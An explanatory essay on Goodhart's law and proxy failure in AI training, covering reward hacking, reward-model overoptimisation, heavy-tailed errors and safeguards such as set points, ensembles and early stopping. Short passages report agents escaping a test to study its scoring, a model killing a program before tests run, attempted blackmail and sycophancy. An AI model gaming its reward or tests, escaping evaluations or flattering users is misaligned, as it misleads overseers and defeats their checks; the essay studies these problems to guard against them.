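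Humans' use of contraception shows that they don't pursue genetic fitness as such. Selection could hardly have given early humans a desire for fitness, because they had no concept of it. Language models, however, have read a great deal about rewards, tests and graders, so they could at least come to desire a high score. In August 2026, METR reported that AI agents that had broken out of a test seemed mainly to want to learn how it was scored.

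In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope rejects the comparison of training to selection and argues that training is more like the learning in a single human lifetime. Selection changes genes, which don't contain what a person learns. Genes build a brain with certain rewards and ways of learning, and the brain then learns from experience. Training, in contrast, directly adjusts the network that produces the behaviour. The closer match for evolution would be Singh and colleagues' search for the best reward function.

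On Pope's view, people who like ice cream grew up with it and their brains rewarded them for eating it, so their taste for it doesn't show that a learned goal went wrong in new surroundings. The *CoinRun* agent, by contrast, learned in one kind of level and then acted in another. Pope's objection seems right about ice cream, but it is weaker for animals that learn little. A mayfly that lays its eggs on asphalt follows an inherited response that worked over water, much as the *CoinRun* agent follows a learned one that worked when the coin was at the end of the level.

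Pope's objection weakens any estimate of AI goal drift based on how far humans have drifted from fitness. It doesn't refute the conclusion that training *may* produce agents that don't pursue their reward, because the *CoinRun* experiments support that conclusion without any comparison to evolution.

AI researcher Alex Turner reaches a similar conclusion in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), arguing that reward is mainly a tool for changing a network. When an action brings reward, training strengthens the computations that led to the action, and the network need not represent the reward at all. The *CoinRun* agent received reward for reaching the coin, but training strengthened its habit of running to the right.

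Ring and Orseau's agent uses the delusion box because they defined it as an agent that calculates future reward and picks the action that yields the most. A trained network might not make this calculation. If it never tries the box, training never reinforces using it. And if it has a different goal and can predict what the box would do, it has a reason to avoid the box, just as people who know that heroin is pleasant have a reason not to try it.

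The inoculation experiments fit Turner's account well. Two models received the same reward for the same kind of cheating, but only one became broadly dishonest, because their instructions differed by a few words. If reward alone determined a model's goals, those words shouldn't have mattered. Turner doesn't rule out agents that seek reward, though. An agent that has often gained by studying how a test works could well learn to pursue a high score, and METR's observations suggest that some have.

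Heylighen draws a more reassuring lesson from the comparison. Living things have to maintain themselves, and natural selection gave them drives to survive, grow and compete. A language model doesn't maintain itself, and it stops if its power fails. Its goals come from its users, and it has learned preferences but no drives of its own. Heylighen therefore sees no reason for it to want to dominate people, and thinks the real problem is getting it to apply human values sensibly while it helps people.

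But an agent can pursue a goal that nobody gave it without having a drive to survive. The *CoinRun* agent has no body to maintain, and it still runs past the coin. A model that makes a program quit before the tests can run isn't pursuing the programmer's goal of working code. Heylighen accepts that reward hacking is a real problem and that a model might try something like blackmail as a step towards a user's goal, but he expects better training and safeguards to deal with these problems. In Anthropic's experiments, standard safety training removed the misconduct from conversations but not from other work.

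An agent might also want to survive as a means to something else, as Ring and Orseau's reward-maximising agent does. Heylighen answers that there are too many ways to gain power or remove obstacles for any agent to work them all out. This is a fair objection to idealised agents that consider every possible future, but it is less convincing for real ones, which only have to find a few steps that work. A chess program finds winning moves without examining every line of play.

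Heylighen is more persuasive about which goals to expect in AI systems. Humans descend from animals that competed for food, mates and rank, while developers keep the models that people find useful. Selection for usefulness should be more likely to produce a system that is too eager to please, as GPT-4o was, than one that seeks power, although models also learn from text written by people who crave power.

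## When does pursuing a proxy harder do harm, and what limits it?

In the 1970s, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to break down once governments used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea, now known as *Goodhart's law*, a more general form: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies it to tests of AI. A test is informative while scores correlate with ability, and becomes less so once developers train on its questions or report only their best results.

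Taken literally, the law is too strong. Monkeys have pursued sweetness for millions of years, and it still leads them to food. A more useful theory would explain which proxies fail when pursued harder, and how hard they can be pursued before they fail.

### The pressure on a proxy

In 1902, the French government of Hanoi paid residents for dead rats, and later for just the tails. Residents handed in thousands of tails, but people soon noticed live rats without tails in the streets, and some residents were breeding rats for the reward. When the payments ended, the breeders released their rats and the population surged.

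In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) argue that proxies fail through the same process in brains, markets, machine learning and evolution. A *regulator*, such as a government, rewards or selects *agents* by a proxy for its goal. If the proxy is imperfect, the resulting pressure makes the proxy a worse guide to the goal. They call any resulting divergence a proxy failure, even if the proxy still does some good.

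The pressure arises only when the proxy has consequences for the agents and some ways of raising it serve the goal less well than others. When people were paid for rat tails, killing a rat produced a tail and reduced the number of rats. Cutting off a tail and letting the rat go produced only the tail, while blocking a sewer would have reduced the number of rats but earned nothing. The payments therefore encouraged people to get tails in the easiest way. No one has to intend this, because if selection keeps whatever scores best, random variation will eventually produce the easiest way to score well. John and colleagues expect more complex systems to offer more such shortcuts, but they acknowledge that this still needs rigorous testing.

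A proxy can remain useful even when it is pursued harder. If every school gives higher grades, the grades may still show which students did better. Some signals are also hard to fake because the quality they indicate produces them, as when only a large animal can make a very deep call. The regulator that sets the proxy may also be under selection. A firm that pays its staff for the wrong thing can lose business to its rivals, whereas a public office that makes the same mistake may continue for years.

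Critics replied in commentaries published with the article. One objected that runaway sexual selection, often used to explain peacocks' tails, isn't a failure. A long tail may reveal little about a male's health, but a peahen that chooses a long-tailed mate tends to have long-tailed sons, which other peahens prefer. As long as the sons' extra matings outweigh the harm their tails do them, the choice still brings her more descendants. The objection succeeds if the final goal is fitness, because the tail could be called a failed proxy only if the goal were healthy offspring.

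Another commentary pointed out that many *heuristics*, or rules of thumb, rely on proxies without failing like this. For example, people can often guess which of two foreign cities is larger by choosing the one they have heard of. The critics suggest that heuristics stay reliable when the regulator's and agents' goals are aligned. This example also lacks feedback, because a stranger's guess gives people in the city no reason to make it better known. Heuristics therefore limit how widely the theory applies, but they fit its first condition.

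### Errors that only waste effort

Suppose a company has a large number of candidate answers to a question and rates each one with a proxy:

proxy score = true value + error

The true value and the error are independent, and each follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An answer with a proxy score of 4 then has an expected true value of 2, because on average the error contributed half of the score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula, which for means of 0 is

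expected true value = proxy score × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true value and E is the variance of the error. If E rises to 3, a score of 4 implies a true value of only 1. But a higher score always implies a higher true value, so stricter selection still helps. The company gets less than the scores promise, and it does no harm by pursuing them.

Some errors in a proxy don't even waste effort. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that scores every answer too high by the same amount, so it still ranks them perfectly.

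David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, whose 2018 classification Gao and colleagues use, call the loss from random error *regressional*. They describe three other ways a proxy can go wrong, and the length of an answer can illustrate all of them:

- **Extremal:** longer answers are better within the usual range, but a 50-page answer is worse than a 2-page one.
- **Causal:** informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative.
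- **Adversarial:** an agent learns how the scoring works and deliberately manipulates it.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports that changing a model's instructions raised a score for its explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The score rose because the model imitated the expected vocabulary, but the model identified defects no more precisely than before.

### Rare errors that take over

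Random error can do more damage if it is occasionally huge. Suppose the company's proxy is exactly right for most answers but overrates one answer in 10,000 by ten points. The company keeps only the answers that score above a cutoff.

| Cutoff | Share of kept answers with the error | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% | 2.4 |
| 3 | 7% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 76% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 99.7% | 0.01 |

Raising the cutoff from 2 to 3 increases the average true value of the answers that pass. Above 3, excellent answers become rarer than scoring mistakes, and at a cutoff of 5 almost every answer that passes is an ordinary one with a mistaken score. At a cutoff of 12, even mis-scored answers would need a true value above 2 to pass, so the average would rise again.

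Selecting harder on a proxy can eventually lose all its benefit if the proxy's error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of a very large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. There are then always larger errors to find. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that as the cutoff for selection rises, the average true value of whatever passes can fall back to the average of everything. Their proof requires the error to be independent of the true value and to have a sufficiently heavier tail. If the error's tail shrinks very fast, as a normal distribution's does, and true value has no upper limit, the average keeps rising. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a worse outcome for some heavy-tailed errors, in which more selection lowers the true value.

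As an agent pursues a proxy harder, true reward can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) describes conditions under which each pattern occurs.

Heavy-tailed errors can also defeat a common safeguard. Developers who train a language model on a learned reward often penalise it for departing from the original model's behaviour. They measure this departure by *KL divergence*, which is zero when both models give every answer the same probability and grows as the probabilities move apart. But a model can greatly raise its average reward with very little divergence by occasionally giving an answer that has an enormous mistaken reward.

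Suppose the original model's average reward is 0, and one answer in a billion has a reward of at least 1,000. If training raises the frequency of such answers to one in a thousand, they add at least 1 to the average reward, and the KL divergence is only about 0.013. If instead one answer in 10¹⁸ has a reward of a million, raising that frequency to one in a million also adds about 1, with a divergence of about 0.00003. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with a heavy-tailed reward, the average can rise to any level while the divergence stays arbitrarily small. The rest of the model's answers barely change, so their true value doesn't improve.

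The proof shows that such models exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues examined two published reward models and found that their rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text with an unusually high reward. Using the best such text in 1% of outputs would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 and produced a divergence of about 13.

Light-tailed errors don't guarantee safety either, because they may depend on the true value. In an example based on one by Kwa and colleagues, a proxy is perfect for very good and very bad answers but has large, normally distributed errors for answers with true values between −1 and 1. The errors average zero at every true value, but the highest scores still come almost entirely from the mediocre answers, so selection can't raise the true value much above 1, however strict it is.

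### When the proxy leaves something out

A proxy can also do harm without any random error. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study an agent whose proxy counts some of the things people value and omits others that draw on the same resources. In their example, the designers of a website that recommends content care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, but the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the example caps the sum of the squares of the four quantities at 100.

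Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each, diversity and well-being start at 5 each, and nothing can fall below 0.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the site has spare capacity, so the agent can raise the proxy without reducing diversity or well-being. After that, every gain in revenue or engagement reduces diversity or well-being. The first of these reductions do little harm, but the last do severe harm, and the site ends up worse than it started.

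The agent always drives the omitted quantities to their lowest possible levels if it maximises the proxy. If diversity were still above its minimum, the agent could reduce it slightly and use the freed attention to raise revenue, so the proxy wouldn't yet be at its maximum. The full result, that true value can fall below any level one cares to name, depends on these conditions:

1. The proxy omits at least one quantity that people value.
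2. The proxy always rises with more of anything it counts, and true value always rises with more of anything people value.
3. The quantities compete for limited resources.
4. The agent pursues a fixed proxy all the way to its maximum.
5. Changing the world far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or very bad. This is typical when returns diminish or costs rise.
6. At least one omitted quantity can fall far enough.

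Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a 2026 philosophical analysis, argues that these conditions don't identify the right cases. Suppose the true value is happiness x plus beauty y, with 2ˣ + 2ʸ at most 20 and neither below 0. An agent that maximises happiness alone gives up all the beauty and ends with about 4.25 units of happiness. It would give up more beauty if beauty could fall below 0. If it started with 3 of each, the total has fallen from 6 to 4.25. If it started with 2 of each, the total has risen from 4 to 4.25, even though the proxy, the agent and the resources are the same.

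Neth also objects that the fifth condition rules out any true value with a lower limit. A proxy can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes a condition called *Actual Balance* instead. It holds if some omitted quantity is now above its minimum, and every possible world with that quantity at its minimum is worse than the present one. Starting with 3 of each satisfies the condition, because a world without beauty is worth at most 4.25, but starting with 2 of each doesn't. In another of Neth's examples, a university department rewards its members for the number of papers they publish. If papers with no significance would leave the department's research worse than it is today, no matter how many were published, then pursuing the number far enough will do harm.

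Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. Once a proof has shown that the agent minimises everything the proxy omits, the condition adds only that this outcome is worse than the present. But it does give designers something to check, namely whether the world could lose all of something unmeasured and still be better off. The result concerns only the end of the process, so it doesn't show how soon the harm begins.

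### Is any proxy completely safe?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy *unhackable* if raising its expected reward can never lower the expected true reward. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. If the proxy counts only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning those two would earn twice the true reward. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, a higher score never means a lower true reward, because it requires cleaning at least one more of those two rooms, which makes up for leaving the kitchen dirty.

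Even the better proxy becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random what to do. A plan that has a one-in-ten chance of cleaning the attic and otherwise does nothing has an expected proxy reward of 0.1. Cleaning only the kitchen has a proxy reward of 0 but a true reward of 1. The proxy therefore ranks the random plan, which is nearly useless, above cleaning the kitchen.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all the plans open to an agent, including those that involve chance, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks the plans exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all plans as equal. The same is true when only plans that are nearly the best by the proxy are considered. But if the agent can choose only from a finite list of plans, there is always a useful proxy that is unhackable without matching the true ranking exactly.

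Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict. A robot trained on the attic and the bedroom would learn to clean both rather than leave the attic to chance, so a hackable proxy may never cause harm. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts a definition from Laidlaw and colleagues that is closer to what designers care about. It starts with a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some existing behaviour. Hacking occurs if maximising that proxy produces less true reward than the existing behaviour did.

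### Measuring the rise and fall

To measure over-optimisation, Gao and colleagues needed a true reward that was easy to compute, so they used a large reward model as the "gold" standard in place of human judges. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on these comparisons to serve as proxies. They then raised the proxy reward using either reinforcement learning or *best-of-n* sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one.

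With both methods, the gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gain in gold reward R fitted these formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β how strongly further optimisation offsets that rise. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which means choosing among about 1,400 answers. The gain falls to zero when d is 5, but that would take about 200 billion answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

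Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were almost useless. Making the language model larger had little effect on when the gold reward peaked, though the larger model started out better and had less to gain.

If the proxy's errors were independent and normal, a higher proxy score would always imply a higher true value, so such errors can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data, the extremal case. They also warn that their formulas may fail for models that can deliberately manipulate a proxy. The experiment used one reward model in place of people, so it couldn't measure the gap between what people choose and what they really want.

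Later studies found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) studied models rewarded for meeting a checklist of criteria. On a difficult medical test, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. On a science test, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

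Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of feedback can support. They derived a formula from a simplified model in which an agent picks among answers with normally distributed values:

greatest gain ∝ √(the smaller of ln M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. The symbol ∝ means "is roughly proportional to". Allowing more divergence helps only until K reaches ln M, and past that point it risks over-optimisation. More feedback helps very slowly. If feedback is the limit, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion, because ln M has to be four times as large. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a formula of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results. It held for proxies of three sizes and for noisy feedback.

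*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) concludes that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. But the paper also proves that even a little information is enough to improve on the present if the agent's capabilities are suitably limited. The danger of this kind of imperfect proxy therefore depends on how capable the agent is.

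### Ways to limit the harm

Each of the usual safeguards removes a condition that the harm depends on, and each has a requirement of its own.

| Safeguard | Condition it removes | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Set points | More always counts as better | A suitable level at which to stop |
| Several proxies | A single error can decide the choice | Proxies that make different errors |
| Late feedback | The proxy stays fixed | Information about what the proxy omits |
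| Stopping early | The agent maximises the proxy fully | Some way to tell when to stop |
| Penalties for departing from known behaviour | The agent can move far from where the proxy works | A measure of departure that tracks the harm |

### Set points and satiation

Keramati and Gutkin's drive has a set point, so a thirsty animal stops gaining reward from water once it has had enough. Set points could protect the website in the same way. If the designers set targets of 5 for revenue and engagement, the agent would gain nothing by taking resources from diversity and well-being to exceed them. The true value would then reach 20 and stay there. With targets of 7, it would fall back to 16, so a badly placed set point protects the website much less.

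Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe they describe, because no answer can have an enormous mistaken score. But unlike a reward with a set point, a bounded reward can keep rising towards its limit forever. If the website's reward approached 1 as revenue and engagement grew, the agent would still sacrifice diversity for tiny increases in reward. A limit can also remove important information. Kwa and colleagues point out that a stock-trading agent with a capped reward has no incentive to limit the size of its biggest losses.

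Even an agent that is given a set point may not stay near it. *BioBlue* (Roland Pihlakas and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could keep one or more quantities near a target over many steps. The models often managed this at first and seemed to understand the task. Later in the same run, some began to increase a quantity without limit, or attended to one target and neglected the others. The models received the targets as written instructions, so the tests show that instructions may not be enough, but not what would happen if training had rewarded the models for staying near the targets.

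### Several proxies and late feedback

Averaging several proxies can cancel out some of their errors. In the example with normal errors, a score of 4 on one proxy gave an expected true value of 2. If two proxies with independent errors average 4, the expected true value is 2.67, and with four proxies it is 3.2.

The benefit is much larger for rare, huge errors. In the example where one score in 10,000 was ten points too high, a cutoff of 5 left an average true value of 0.01. If an answer must pass that cutoff on two proxies that make such errors independently, the average rises to about 5, because both proxies will rarely be wrong about the same answer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes a related method, in which developers train several reward models and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. *Rubric Dropout* instead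 leaves out part of the checklist during training.

None of this helps if every proxy has the same flaw. As Neth notes, a set of proxies can still omit something nobody can measure. For example, ten measures of revenue and engagement would not protect the website's community.

Late feedback can supply what the first proxy left out. In Dayan's account of taste, for example, feedback from the gut eventually corrects the early estimate based on sweetness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how designers could do something similar by changing the proxy as conditions change. At any moment, it should count the quantities that add the most true value for the resources they use. For the website, these are revenue and engagement at the start, because they are the lowest and so take the fewest resources to raise. Once all four quantities reach 5, that advantage disappears and the designers should stop.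 If the agent wastes no resources and doesn't change the world too fast for people to react, this method guarantees improvement at every step until no choice of proxy has an advantage.

Neth replies that designers use proxies because they can't measure everything that matters, but this remedy requires them to know how much each quantity matters at every moment. This objection to the guarantee is serious, but less so for feedback that is accurate but slow or expensive, such as a yearly survey of the website's users. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback* proves that its method of correcting a proxy satisfies Laidlaw and colleagues' test, so the agent does at least as well as the existing behaviour.

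Gao and colleagues estimate the value of repeated feedback from their formula. If developers divide the same total distance d into k rounds and train a new proxy for each, the final gold reward rises by

βd ln k

With β at 0.2 and d at 5, going from one round to two adds 0.69, and going from eight to sixteen adds only the same amount. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* likewise concludes that retraining on fresh feedback slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each time.

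### Stopping early and staying close

If true value rises before it falls, an agent can keep most of the gain by stopping in time. Neth suggests that people let it pursue a proxy until things start getting worse, then stop it and look for a better proxy. They would only have to tell whether true value was rising or falling, not measure it exactly. Even this can be hard, because the harm may appear only after a delay, or something unrelated to the agent may cause it. The agent must also let people switch it off.

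In the medical experiment, the best time to stop was around step 240, but this was visible only in the gold score, because the proxy score was still rising. Aouad and colleagues offer a way to choose a stopping point in advance, with a formula that ties the permitted divergence to the amount of feedback. The formula also depends on how much of the feedback is relevant to each new question, which developers would have to estimate.

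In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty on KL divergence worked much like stopping early and offered no more protection. At any given distance from the original model, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty. They caution that this result may depend on the details of training. Heavy-tailed errors could make the penalty fail altogether.

KL divergence measures how much an agent's actions change, but a small change in actions can have large consequences. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore proposed penalising changes in the situations an agent reaches instead of changes in its actions. Kwa and colleagues note that the heavy-tail problem remains if this new penalty also uses KL divergence.

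Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a more direct restriction, forbidding the agent to change anything the proxy omits. The website could then raise revenue and engagement only by using its spare capacity, and it would stop at a true value of 20. If designers also keep changing which quantities the agent may trade against each other, the process leads to the best possible outcome. But the agent must hold constant a long list of things its designers left out, often because they couldn't measure them or didn't think of them. Researchers have instead tried penalising changes to the world in general, but many tasks, such as cleaning an office, consist of changing it.
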